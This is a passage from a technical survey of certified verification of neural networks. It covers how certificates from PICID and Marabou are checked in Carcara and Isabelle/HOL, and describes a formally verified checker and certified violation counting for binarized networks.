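| Benchmark | Valid | Holey | Invalid | Out of time or memory | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST_FC | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 527 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 54 |

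Carcara finished checking 532 certificates and found 527 (99.1%) valid. PICID gave 598 UNSAT answers in all, so a user would have a valid certificate for only 88% of them overall, and for six out of ten on Cersyve.

General-purpose SMT solvers are not competitive on these networks. In preliminary tests, cvc5 solved no ACAS Xu queries within two hours. NeuralSAT, a verifier with its own certificate format, did better, returning UNSAT on 135 ACAS Xu queries in an average of 76 seconds. Its certificates contain less detail than PICID's, and its checker has to call an optimisation solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. That checker confirmed 58 certificates and took 47 minutes on average. PICID solved fewer queries than NeuralSAT but produced 98 valid certificates.

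### The unsound answer

On one Cersyve query, PICID answered UNSAT and Marabou answered SAT. PICID was wrong, and its certificate was holey.

The holes come from Farkas vectors that fail Marabou's own test. When a vector fails, Marabou marks that part of the search for a more reliable solver to redo, and PICID writes the clause with a rule called "hole" instead of la_generic. The rest of the certificate can rely on the clause, but Carcara won't report the result as valid. In this case, the holes corresponded to the parts of the search where PICID may have missed the violation, probably because of rounding errors.

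Someone who treats only "valid" as confirmation would therefore not have accepted the false answer. But a hole doesn't show that an answer is false. The baseline also produced two holey certificates on Cersyve, and Marabou's earlier rejected leaves on ACAS Xu all turned out to be UNSAT. A hole identifies a specific clause to recheck, which is much less work than repeating the whole search.

The two invalid certificates are also from Cersyve, for queries on which only PICID answered UNSAT. Marabou had not marked the faulty steps as holes, so without an outside checker these answers would have looked like any others.

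### Where the certificates begin

PICID's certificates, like Marabou's own, begin only after preprocessing. Marabou settled 54 of the UNSAT queries before the search began, so those answers have no certificate. For the other queries, Carcara compares the assumptions with a file that describes the query after preprocessing. Isac and colleagues leave certificates for preprocessing to future work and note that SMT solvers have had the same difficulty.

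The MNIST_FC results depend on a further step that the certificates don't check. Each property can be violated in nine ways, and PICID can't yet handle such alternatives in one query, so the team split each property into nine queries beforehand. The property holds only if all nine are UNSAT, and no certificate confirms that the nine queries cover every possible violation.

PICID also supports only ReLU networks so far. It does not use the symbolic methods that speed up the fastest verifiers, because these methods are hard to express as certificates.

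A verified checker would not ensure that the certificate refutes the original problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes an SMT solver, Sundance, that ignores some commands in its input, including the one that withdraws earlier assertions. A formally verified checker rightly accepted the resulting certificate, which was a correct refutation of a different problem from the one in the input file. A mistake in Marabou's preprocessing would have the same effect.

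## Checking network certificates in Isabelle/HOL

Carcara can check PICID's certificates, but nobody has proved Carcara correct. The theorem prover Isabelle/HOL can remove this weakness in two ways. The first is proof reconstruction, which produces a theorem that the query has no solution. The second is a checking function that developers prove correct once and export as an ordinary program.

Isabelle can already reconstruct certificates in Alethe, the format PICID uses. An exported checker for networks would be new, although Isabelle users have built several of its parts. As of 2026, Isac and colleagues knew of only one formally verified checker for certificates about ReLU networks, the one in Imandra.

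### How Isabelle replays a certificate

All proof methods outside Isabelle's kernel are programs called tactics, which have to build their results from the kernel's few basic inferences. A faulty tactic can therefore fail or run forever, but it can't prove anything false.

Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool sends the statement a user wants to prove to several external solvers, including SMT solvers. If a solver finds a proof, Isabelle proves the statement again before accepting it, often by replaying the solver's certificate.

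Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, made this machinery available for problems that come from outside Isabelle. Their function check_smt takes an SMT-LIB file with the problem and an Alethe file with the certificate, which are the same two inputs that Carcara needs. It works as follows:

1. It reads the problem, declares the variables and imports the assertions as assumptions.
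2. It parses the certificate and converts each formula into Isabelle's own notation.
3. It matches the certificate's assumptions with the assertions. If they are not written identically, a general-purpose tactic tries to show that they mean the same.
4. For each step, it calls a tactic written for that step's rule. The tactic proves the step's clause as an Isabelle theorem.

The last step derives the empty clause, which yields a theorem that the assertions contradict one another. The tactics don't need to be proved correct, because the kernel checks the proof that each run produces. The user must still trust the code that reads the problem file, since an error there would give a theorem about a different query.

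### Replaying a Farkas vector

Farkas vectors reach Isabelle as la_generic steps. Schurr, Fleury and Desharnais (2021), in *Reliable Reconstruction of Fine-Grained Proofs in a Proof Assistant*, describe the tactic for this rule. In the example with output |x|, the left leaf became a clause with four parts, stating that equation (5), f₁ ≤ 0, f₂ ≤ 1 or y ≥ 1.5 is false. All four coefficients are 1. The tactic proves the clause like this:

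1. It rewrites the clause as an implication: if all four statements hold, then False follows.
2. It multiplies each statement by its coefficient and adds up the results, which gives the same sum as the Imandra checker's test of this leaf.
3. Isabelle's simplifier cancels the variables, leaving −0.5 ≥ 0, and reduces this to False.

The Imandra checker adds two fractions by calling a library, whereas Isabelle represents a number as a formula built from its binary digits, and its simplifier has to prove that one such formula equals another.

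That makes little difference for a leaf with four statements. But an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and a Farkas vector that uses every equation brings all of them into one sum. The tactic would have to multiply, add and cancel all those terms by inference, and repeat this for each new vector.

Supplying the coefficients still saves a great deal of work. An older Isabelle tactic, linarith, searches for them itself, which takes longer than replaying a step that includes them. Linarith also finds only integer coefficients. When the variables are integers, the newer tactic may also have to round a bound (2x < 3 becomes x ≤ 1). Network queries don't need this rounding because their variables are real numbers.

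### How fast replay is on other problems

Lachnitt and colleagues tested check_smt on problems from Isabelle itself. The problems came from 5,000 statements in 50 randomly chosen Isabelle developments, and each family of problems added a different number of background facts to the same statements. Two SMT solvers, cvc5 and veriT, had five minutes to solve each problem, and Isabelle had 20 minutes to replay each certificate. Three of the seven families show the range:

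| Facts added | cvc5: solved / replayed | cvc5: mean replay time | veriT: solved / replayed | veriT: mean replay time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,327 / 1,326 | 0.39 s | 1,305 / 1,295 | 0.13 s |
| 128 | 2,524 / 2,508 | 0.52 s | 2,331 / 2,307 | 0.21 s |
| 1,024 | 2,924 / 2,906 | 1.30 s | 2,607 / 2,560 | 0.33 s |

The means cover only problems that both solvers solved. Across all seven families, Isabelle replayed 99.4% of the cvc5 certificates and 98.8% of the veriT certificates. The cvc5 certificates take more time to replay, partly because they are longer and partly because developers tuned Isabelle's tactics to veriT's output.

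These are good results for Sledgehammer's users, but the certificates are tiny compared with those in network verification. Their average length ranges from about 100 to 270 lines, so Isabelle needs roughly one to five milliseconds per line. Lachnitt and colleagues also warn that problems generated from Isabelle are structured differently from those in the standard SMT-LIB collection. Network queries differ from both, with long sums of decimals and very little logic.

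Replay failures are more worrying for networks. Failed replays often time out on a hole or on a rule that is hard to check, and Lachnitt and colleagues give la_generic as an example of such a rule. In PICID's certificates, every refuted leaf and every bound-tightening lemma needs a la_generic step.

Schurr and colleagues measured the time taken by each part of an earlier version that supported only veriT. Resolution steps took 14.7% of the total, parsing took 10.3%, and a rule for replacing equals by equals took 9.8%. Single resolution steps are quick but very common. The la_generic steps were slow on average, but other kinds of steps were far more frequent, so la_generic did not dominate the total time, though it probably would in a network certificate.

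Isabelle also gets some of its published speed by skipping steps. For instance, veriT uses several steps to rename a bound variable, and Isabelle skips them because it ignores the names of bound variables. Isabelle still fully proves the final theorem, but Schurr and colleagues point out that it doesn't confirm every step of the certificate. PICID would gain little from this, since the skipped steps mostly concern "for all" and "there exists" statements, which network queries don't contain.

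### Would PICID's certificates pass?

Isac and colleagues ran all their checks in Carcara and report no run in Isabelle, so the route is available but unmeasured.

PICID uses little of the format, which is one reason for optimism. The complete example certificate in the PICID paper uses four rules, all of which Isabelle's tactics cover: la_generic, resolution, and two that split an if-then-else statement into clauses.

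The size of the certificates is the obvious obstacle. Carcara, a compiled program that computes each sum directly, took 503 seconds on average to check the ACAS Xu certificates that PICID produced without parallel solving. Isabelle has to do the same sums by inference, so it would probably take much longer. Lachnitt and colleagues call Isabelle's certificate parser rather inefficient, which could matter a lot for a certificate of 100,000 lines, though it hardly matters for one of 200.

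Small differences in how programs read the format could also cause failures. In the PICID paper's example, one lemma step gives the bound i₂ ≥ 0 the coefficient −2, although the sum works only with 2. A checker accepts the step if it ignores the sign and rejects it otherwise. The example also writes the bound i₁ ≤ 1 with a plain 1, whereas the current Alethe standard treats 1 as an integer and 1.0 as a real number. Only a test in Isabelle can show whether either detail causes a failure.

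The history of the cvc5 integration suggests that such details matter. Lachnitt and colleagues had hoped to reuse Isabelle's Alethe support unchanged. They found missing rules, ambiguous documentation and code that worked for veriT's output but not for other output that followed the standard. Even after their paper appeared, the integration was not ready for everyday use. In October 2025, Blanchette reported in the mailing-list thread *Architecture problem* that he had tried cvc5 on a one-line lemma in a development version of Isabelle and got an error. The error arose because cvc5 rejected an option classed as experimental, so it need not affect certificates from PICID.

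Timing a sample of steps would show fairly quickly whether replaying a whole certificate takes an hour or a month. Lachnitt and colleagues added a tool to Carcara called slice, which cuts a single step out of a certificate and turns it into a small problem of its own. Someone could use it to extract a few hundred la_generic steps from PICID's ACAS Xu certificates, run them through check_smt, and multiply the average time by the total number of steps.

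If a certificate has a hole, Isabelle has to prove the missing clause without help from the certificate, and would most likely run out of time. Isabelle could never complete the replay for the one query on which PICID wrongly answered UNSAT, because doing so would prove something false.

### A checking function proved correct once

In the second route, as in Imandra, developers first prove the checking function correct. Isabelle then translates it into a language such as Haskell. The resulting program performs no logical inference, so its running time depends only on the arithmetic and the data structures.

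Clune et al. (2026) describe the same choice for SMT solvers in general. Isabelle replays the solvers' certificates step by step, while SMTCoq, a tool for the Rocq prover, checks them with a procedure that has been proved correct.

In *Proof Synthesis and Reflection for Linear Arithmetic*, Chaieb and Nipkow implemented procedures for linear arithmetic in Isabelle/HOL both as tactics that build a proof for every problem and as functions that they proved correct and then ran inside the logic. The functions were 10 to 100 times faster. These procedures decide quantified formulas and don't check certificates, so the speedup for network certificates could be quite different.

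Isabelle users have already built and exported a checker that uses Farkas coefficients. Thiemann (2018), in *Extending a Verified Simplex Algorithm*, describes CeTA, which checks proofs that programs terminate or satisfy a safety property. It is verified in Isabelle/HOL and runs as a Haskell program. One of Thiemann's examples is a loop that repeats two assignments while x is below 1000:

```
y := 3y - x - 1500;
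x := x + 1;
```

The claim is that if y ≤ x holds before a round of the loop, it also holds afterwards. Suppose it doesn't, and write x′ and y′ for the new values. Since all the values are integers, this gives a list of inequalities, and the certificate supplies a multiplier for each. The ones with a non-zero multiplier are:

| Multiplier | Inequality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −x + y ≤ 0 | The claim holds before the round |
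| 1 | x ≤ 999 | The loop is still running |
| 1 | x − 3y + y′ ≤ −1500 | New value of y |
| 1 | x − x′ ≤ −1 | New value of x |
| 1 | x′ − y′ ≤ −1 | The claim fails after the round |

The weighted sum is 0 ≤ −503, which is false, so the claim can't fail. Checking a leaf of a network certificate works the same way but involves more terms.

Thiemann also warns that, because the multipliers arrive as a bare list, the tool that writes them and the checker that reads them must put the inequalities in the same order. Making CeTA and one such tool use the same order took several rounds of changes to both programs. Marabou's vectors carry the same risk, although at worst the checker would reject good certificates. Alethe avoids the problem by attaching each coefficient to a statement in the same step.

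### Verifying the solver instead

CeTA also contains a small verified solver for users who have no certificate. With a built-in solver, there is only one program to install and no format to agree on, but the proof is much larger. The solver's core is a formalisation of the simplex algorithm by Spasić and Marić, 8,134 lines long, which Thiemann extended to 9,956 lines. By contrast, the Imandra proof of the polynomial Farkas lemma took nearly 200 lines.

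The solver that Thiemann describes is too slow for networks. It rewrites a formula as a list of purely linear cases and then runs simplex on each, and every ReLU neuron can double the length of the list. Rocq-NN-Roll, a verified network verifier written in Rocq, has a similar limitation. According to Isac and colleagues, it scales only to networks with a few neurons.

Verified simplex could still help fill the holes in PICID's certificates. In many cases the missing clause should follow from a single linear problem, which the verified algorithm could solve again in exact arithmetic. Thiemann's version also returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold together. For a hole, the core would show which neurons' phases matter. Nobody has reported trying this on networks, and problems with hundreds of variables may be too large for it.

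### A verified function for four rules

A verified checker for PICID would not have to support all of Alethe. The four rules in the example certificate, which also cover bound-tightening lemmas and the reasoning of the SAT solver, would go a long way. The soundness proof could be short. Take any solution x of the query and show that each rule preserves truth at x:

- **If-then-else:** if "if p then q, else r" is true at x, then so are "p or r" and "not p or q".
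- **la_generic:** if every part of the clause were false at x, the weighted sum would be a false inequality between numbers that is true at x. So at least one part is true.
- **Resolution:** if "q or r" and "not q or s" are both true at x, then so is "r or s".

By induction over the steps, every clause in the certificate is true at x. But the empty clause is never true, so x can't exist.

This argument uses neither a tree nor changing lists of bounds, which took up much of the Imandra proof. It would also cover bound-tightening lemmas from the start. The remaining work is programming, with some proof: data types for clauses and steps, a reader for the two files, and a representation of long sums that is fast enough for 13,000 weights.

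### A model of the network

So far, both routes end with a theorem or an answer about a query. Proving something about a network also requires a definition of that network in Isabelle. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) provides one for feed-forward networks, in which data passes through the layers in one direction. Brucker and Stell first published their work in November 2025 in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle developments that also contains the simplex formalisation.

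Brucker and Stell define networks in three ways. One is a textbook-style graph of neurons and connections, and the other two are sequences of layers, represented with either lists or vectors and matrices. They recommend lists for verifying a particular network, because Isabelle can execute them efficiently, and matrices for proving general facts about networks. They also prove that the list and matrix versions compute the same results, so a user can prove a fact in one version and apply it in the other. The activation functions they support include ReLU.

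The development can import a network from TensorFlow.js, a machine-learning library for JavaScript that stores a network's structure in a JSON file and its weights in a binary file. The importer decodes both files and generates the Isabelle definitions, so users don't have to type in the weights.

Brucker and Stell verified safety and correctness properties of two example networks, Compass and the line classifier Grid, in what they present as a small case study. The proofs apply Isabelle's own proof methods directly to the network's definition, with no external verifier or certificate. This gives very strong assurance, but Isabelle has to do the search that Marabou or PICID would otherwise do.

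### Connecting the network to the query

The missing theorem would show that every violation of the property gives a solution of the query. The Imandra checker lacks this theorem too. For the equations and the ReLU constraints, the proof should be routine, because they restate how the network computes its output.

The bounds are harder, because Marabou's preprocessing narrows the ranges of many variables and Isabelle would have to prove each new bound. Interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it, would be a natural way to prove them. Brucker and Stell's development already uses an Isabelle library for interval analysis.

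The importer and the SMT-LIB file would also have to use exactly the same weights. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number displayed as 0.1 is actually 0.100000001490116119384765625. If the importer uses one value and the SMT-LIB file uses the other, the certificate refutes a query about a slightly different network from the one imported. Finally, the verification competition distributes its networks in the ONNX format, so someone would have to extend the importer or convert the files.

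### Using the result in a larger proof

Komendantskaya's car example needed more than a theorem about the network, and so do most safety arguments. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, extended Vehicle, which previously exported specifications only to Agda, to Isabelle/HOL, Rocq and Imandra. Where she used three lemmas, they use two claims about a system with a network N:

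ψ(N),  and for every function f, ψ(f) implies that the system with f as its controller is safe.

Here ψ is a property of the network's inputs and outputs.

Their main example is a car on a straight road in a cross-wind. The wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time, and the car's position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network receives the current sensor reading s and the previous reading p, and decides how to change the car's sideways velocity. The property ψ(N) is that whenever s and p both lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

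|N(s, p) + 2s − p| < 1.25.

Daggitt and colleagues proved in all four provers that a car whose controller has this property never leaves the road. The proof assumes that the controller satisfies ψ. For a particular network, this assumption rests on Marabou's answer, which comes from outside Isabelle.

A certificate could turn the assumption into a theorem. The property fails if the expression between the bars is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25, so a new variable t = N(s, p) + 2s − p gives two queries, one with t ≥ 1.25 and one with t ≤ −1.25. The remaining steps would be:

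1. PICID answers UNSAT on both queries and writes a certificate for each.
2. Isabelle derives two theorems from the certificates, stating that neither query has a solution.
3. The linking theorem shows that any s and p that violate ψ(N) would solve one of the two queries. This proves ψ(N).
4. The user sets f to N in the general proof and obtains a theorem that the car with this network stays on the road.

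Step 2 works directly with proof reconstruction, which produces Isabelle theorems. An Isabelle proof cannot use the verdict that an exported program prints. With a verified checking function, the user would instead have Isabelle evaluate the function on the certificate and then apply the soundness theorem. Fast evaluation relies on Isabelle's code generator, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

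Step 4 doesn't require changing the proof about the car, because that proof already holds for every function f. But N has to be the same function throughout. Vehicle represents a network as a function on tensors, which are arrays of numbers, while Brucker and Stell use lists or matrices. The user would therefore also have to prove that both represent the same function.

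## A verified checker for binarized neural networks

Every checker described so far has to compute long sums of fractions, because ReLU networks compute with real numbers. Binarized neural networks avoid these sums because each weight is 1 or −1 and each neuron outputs a single bit. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier for such networks and a formally verified checker for the verifier's certificates.

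Binarized networks need little memory and run quickly, which suits phones and embedded devices. Because every value is a bit, a SAT solver can also search them for violations. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gives a procedure for translating a binarized network into a SAT formula.

### A neuron that counts

A binarized neuron has inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), weights w₁, …, wₙ and a whole-number bias b. Its output y is true exactly when

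w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0.

If all the weights are 1, the neuron counts its true inputs. An input with weight −1 contributes −xᵢ, which equals ¬xᵢ − 1, where ¬xᵢ is the opposite bit. So y is true exactly when at least k of the inputs are true after flipping those with weight −1, where k is the number of negative weights minus b.

With three weights of 1 and b = −2, the output is true exactly when at least two of the three inputs are true. Knowing two inputs often settles the output:

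| x₁ and x₂ | Output |
|---|---|
| Both true | True, whatever x₃ is |
| Both false | False, whatever x₃ is |
| One true, one false | The same as x₃ |

The reasoning also works from the output back to the inputs. If the output is false and x₁ is true, then x₂ and x₃ must both be false. If the output is true and x₁ is false, then x₂ and x₃ must both be true.

Six clauses, such as "not x₁, or not x₂, or y", can express this neuron. But a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses of this kind. Practical translations therefore add variables that keep a running count, which reduces the number of clauses to roughly the number of inputs. Even so, according to Yang and colleagues, a network with a few hundred neurons can easily produce millions of variables and clauses.

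### The solver

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) avoids the translation by using MiniSatCS, a SAT solver that works on the counting conditions directly. MiniSatCS can't produce certificates for UNSAT answers because the standard formats have no step for a counting condition.

Yang and colleagues added counting conditions to CryptoMiniSat, a solver that already supported clauses and XOR constraints. An XOR constraint requires an odd number of its statements to be true. Estimating the number of violations requires XOR constraints, but ordinary queries about a network don't.

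For each neuron, the new solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, keeps track of t, the number of inputs known to be true, and r, the number still undecided. (Both count inputs after any flipping.) It then applies four rules:

- If t is at least k, the output is true.
- If t + r is less than k, the output is false.
- If the output is true and t + r equals k, every undecided input is true.
- If the output is false and t equals k − 1, every undecided input is false.

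When the values contradict a neuron's condition, the solver learns a clause that rules out the combination. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 50, its output is false, and 60 of its inputs are true. MiniSatCS would put all 60 inputs in the clause, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only 50, which is enough for a contradiction. The shorter clause rules out more combinations.

### A certificate with neuron steps

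Yang and colleagues illustrate the certificate format with a query that has four variables and five constraints:

- Clause 1: x₁, or not x₂
- Clause 2: not x₁, or x₃
- Clause 3: not x₄
- Neuron: x₄ is true exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true
- XOR: an odd number of x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are true

The neuron has weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1. The query is UNSAT, and its certificate derives seven more clauses:

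| Step | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not x₁, or not x₃ | Neuron and clause 3 |
| 5 | x₂, or not x₃ | Neuron and clause 3 |
| 6 | Not x₃ | Clauses 1, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Not x₁ | Clauses 2 and 6 |
| 8 | Not x₂ | Clauses 1 and 7 |
| 9 | x₁, or x₂, or x₃ | XOR |
| 10 | The empty clause | Clauses 6 to 9 |

Steps 6, 7, 8 and 10 are ordinary clause reasoning, much as in LRAT. The XOR step was already part of an earlier format, and the neuron step is new. In the file, step 4 looks like this:

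```
i cb 4 -1 -3 0 1 u 3 0
```

The letters "i cb" mark a clause that follows from a neuron. The step's number comes next, followed by the clause (−1 stands for "not x₁") and a 0 that ends it. The remaining entries name neuron 1 and clause 3 as the reasons.

To check the step, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, so x₁ and x₃ are both true. That makes at least two of the neuron's three inputs true, so x₄ must be true. But clause 3 makes x₄ false, and this contradiction proves the new clause.

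The certificate passes through three programs. The solver writes a first version, recording neuron steps only if its conflict analysis used them. A converter, FRAT-xor-bnn, then adds details that make checking faster, such as which earlier clauses each step needs, but doesn't check the neuron steps. The verified checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, checks the converted certificate against the original formula, so users don't have to trust the solver or the converter.

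The format restricts the solver a little. Yang and colleagues switched off a technique that replaces one variable with another inside a neuron's condition, because no step in the format can justify the replacement. They also switched off reasoning about neurons during one of the solver's simplification phases.

### The theorem and the executable

The checker's correctness proof is in HOL4, a theorem prover with a small kernel like Isabelle's. The executable comes from CakeML, a functional programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes the general method, which has three stages:

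1. The developers define the checking functions in HOL4 and prove them sound.
2. CakeML's translator turns these definitions into a CakeML program.
3. The verified compiler turns the program into machine code.

The resulting theorem is about the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler, as they do with the OCaml version of the Imandra checker. If the program reports that it has verified an UNSAT answer, the input file contains a well-formed formula that no assignment of true and false satisfies. A run that ends without this report doesn't establish whether the formula is satisfiable. The theorem follows the pattern of the one for cake_lpr, an older CakeML checker for certificates made of plain clauses, which Tan, Heule and Myreen describe in *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*.

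The theorem covers the solver's learned clauses, which the Imandra checker doesn't support, as well as its neuron steps.

Working with neurons directly also means there is less to trust before the checker starts. The neuron in the example takes up one line of the input file:

```
b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0
```

The line lists x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃, then the threshold 2 and the output x₄. The theorem is about this counting condition. If a program had first translated the neuron into clauses, cake_lpr would receive only the clauses, and the user would have to trust the translation.

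A mistake in the line itself would still go unnoticed. Many binarized networks rescale a neuron's sum with decimal numbers before taking its sign, and someone has to convert this condition into a whole-number threshold. For example, 0.7s − 1.9 ≥ 0, where s is the number of true inputs, holds exactly when s is at least 3. If the conversion program rounded the threshold down to 2, the checker could correctly certify a query about the wrong network.

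### A bug that the certificates revealed

While developing the system, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver by running benchmarks through the certificate checks. The solver keeps every condition in the form "at least k", so it has to flip a neuron's inputs when the output is false. For example, if fewer than two of three inputs are true, then at least two of the flipped inputs are true. The solver flipped the inputs but kept watching for the old values, so it miscounted and made incorrect inferences about other variables. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary testing would have had difficulty finding this bug.

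### Solving and checking times

The benchmark has 960 robustness queries about networks of various sizes. A query is satisfiable if changing at most a given number of input bits can change the network's output. Yang and colleagues tested the certificates on the 125 unsatisfiable (UNSAT) queries. The other 835 are satisfiable.

They don't list the sizes of the networks. They say earlier SAT-based methods were limited to hundreds of neurons in a few layers, and that direct support for counting conditions makes thousands of neurons possible.

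They compared their system with two alternatives. One translates the neurons into clauses, solves them with CaDiCaL and checks the certificates with cake_lpr. The other uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of bits. The three-input neuron, for instance, becomes two inequalities:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2y  and  x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 + 2y

Each solver had 500 seconds per query. The averages in the table count every unsolved query as 1,000 seconds:

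| | Clauses | Pseudo-Boolean constraints | Direct counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | CaDiCaL | RoundingSat | CryptoMiniSat-BNN |
| Queries solved, out of 125 | 77 | 123 | 125 |
| Average solving time | 478 s | 72 s | 16 s |
| Checker | cake_lpr | VeriPB | cake_xlrup-BNN |
| Certificates accepted | 77 | 67 | 124 |

The two alternatives fail at different stages. Problems encoded as clauses are hard to solve, but cake_lpr confirmed every certificate that CaDiCaL produced. With pseudo-Boolean constraints, RoundingSat solved nearly everything, but VeriPB confirmed only about half of the certificates in time. Yang and colleagues also ran only an unverified version of VeriPB, although a formally verified one exists.

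On queries that both systems solved, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average 26 times as fast as CaDiCaL, or 9 times as fast when checking time is included. Compared with RoundingSat, it was 3 times as fast at solving alone, but 18 times as fast with checking included. Direct counting therefore saves more solving time when it replaces clauses, and more checking time when it replaces pseudo-Boolean constraints.

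Yang and colleagues report the combined times for solving and checking only as scores that include a penalty for the one failure. Depending on the size of that penalty, the average was 44 to 52 seconds for each of the 124 certified queries. This implies that checking took roughly two to three times as long as solving, compared with almost five times for the Imandra checker on its ReLU networks.

Producing certificates also slows the solver down. In a separate test without certificates, CryptoMiniSat-BNN solved all 960 queries in an average of about one second each, with a maximum of 75 seconds. Even if the 125 UNSAT queries had taken up all of the total solving time, they would have been faster than in the test with certificates. MiniSatCS also solved all 960, in an average of about three seconds each, with a maximum of 309 seconds.

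### Counting the violations

For most of the benchmark queries, a violation exists. Yang and colleagues point out that networks trained on data can be expected to have violations, and that it is more informative to know how common they are. For example, a network with 100 input bits has 79,375,496 inputs that differ from a given image in at most five bits. The network is far more robust if ten of these inputs change its output than if ten million do.

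Their counter is a version of ApproxMC, an algorithm that estimates the number of solutions of a formula. It adds XOR constraints on randomly chosen variables, each of which removes about half the solutions, until few enough remain to list. If 61 solutions remain after 14 constraints, the estimate is 61 × 2¹⁴ = 999,424. A single estimate could be far off, so the algorithm repeats the process with new random constraints and takes the median.

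The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. If N is the true number of solutions and c is the estimate, then

N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so at least 80% of runs give an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. In the example, an estimate of one million corresponds to 1.3% of the nearby inputs, and if the run is one of the accurate ones, the true share is between 0.7% and 2.3%.

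### What a checker can guarantee about an estimate

A certificate can't show that a particular estimate lies within the tolerance. The checker, CertCheck-BNN, instead confirms that the counter followed the algorithm correctly for the random bits it received:

1. A trusted source supplies random bits, and the counter and the checker both use them to construct the same XOR constraints.
2. The counter writes a certificate with the number of XOR constraints it used and the solutions that remained.
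3. The checker tests each solution against the formula and the XOR constraints.
4. To confirm that the list is complete, it has CryptoMiniSat-BNN show that there are no further solutions, and cake_xlrup-BNN checks the certificate for this UNSAT answer.

With δ = 0.2, up to one run in five can produce an estimate that passes every check but is outside the tolerance. A smaller δ makes this error less likely but requires more rounds. The random bits must come from a source independent of the counter, because a faulty or malicious counter could otherwise choose bits that give a misleading estimate. The guarantee also no longer holds if a user repeats the count until a convenient number appears.

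An earlier Isabelle/HOL development proved the probability bound for any type of formula over Boolean variables. Its *Theory CertCheck*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, turns the randomised algorithm into an executable checker, and *Theory CertCheck_CNF_XOR* applies that checker to clauses and XOR constraints. For networks, Yang and colleagues mainly had to define formulas with neurons in Isabelle and apply the general theorems to them.

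A certified count thus depends on proofs in two provers. The program exported from Isabelle accepts the UNSAT verdicts of a program verified in HOL4, so both programs must interpret a neuron's line in the file the same way.

Yang and colleagues compared this system with the same counting method applied to translated clauses, using all 960 queries and a limit of 5,000 seconds for each tool:

| | Clauses | Direct counting |
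|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced | 663 | 832 |
| Estimates certified | 41 | 827 |

Most of the clause-based estimates have no confirmed certificate because the certificates become too large. Each certificate records the value of every variable for each solution, including the extra variables that the translation adds to count a neuron's inputs. The direct system was 218 times as fast as the clause-based one on the queries that both certified, but there were at most 41 of these.

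Producing certificates costs relatively little here. Without them, the direct counter finished 868 queries, 36 more than with them.

### Why whole numbers are cheaper

The checker stores each neuron's input values as a compact row of bits. A neuron with 1,000 inputs can have at most 1,000 true inputs, and a processor can store and compare numbers of that size in a single step. This arithmetic is exact and fast, whereas the Imandra checker has to add fractions that can be dozens of digits long.

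The solver benefits too, because its search involves no rounding. PICID's false UNSAT answer probably came from rounding errors, and Jia and Rinard argue that such errors prevent exact verifiers for real-valued networks from guaranteeing correct answers. The theorem also matches the deployed network more closely when the network is binarized, because the device computes the same counts as the formula describes. A deployed ReLU network rounds its results, so it only approximates the real-number query.

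Much of this advantage comes from counting directly, whereas other methods introduce fractions even though the network has none. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) treats verification as an integer programming problem, with linear inequalities and variables that must be whole numbers. Solvers for such problems usually start by allowing fractions, which can make the inequalities very weak. In the three-input neuron above, when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false, the output must be 1, but with fractions allowed the two inequalities also permit y = 0.5. Kim and Luedtke report that the natural formulation is often hard to solve for this kind of reason, and propose two techniques to improve it.

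### What the restriction costs

Someone who already has a ReLU network can't use the checker on it. They would have to train a binarized replacement, and a certificate for the replacement would prove nothing about the original.

Narodytska and colleagues report that binarized networks perform about as well as floating-point ones on several standard datasets, and Jia and Rinard argue that they are comparably robust. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a binarized network would be good enough for a particular task, such as steering an aircraft.

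The inputs also have to be bits. An ACAS Xu network receives distances and speeds, so a binarized version would need a program to convert each measurement into bits, and a complete safety argument would have to cover that program. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2025) describes a method that accepts continuous inputs, but it uses polynomial optimisation, so its results would need a different kind of certificate.

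Yang and colleagues suggest extending their approach to quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits instead of one. A neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum with more than two possible weights, so a plain count is not enough. The certificate format would need a new kind of step, and the checker would need a soundness proof for that step, but the sums could still use whole numbers.

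## TorchLean: recomputing bound certificates in Lean

α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the 2026 verification competition, doesn't look for contradictions between equations. It computes how small and how large a network's output can be, and answers UNSAT if the forbidden outputs lie outside that range. A certificate for such an answer consists of bounds for every operation in the network.

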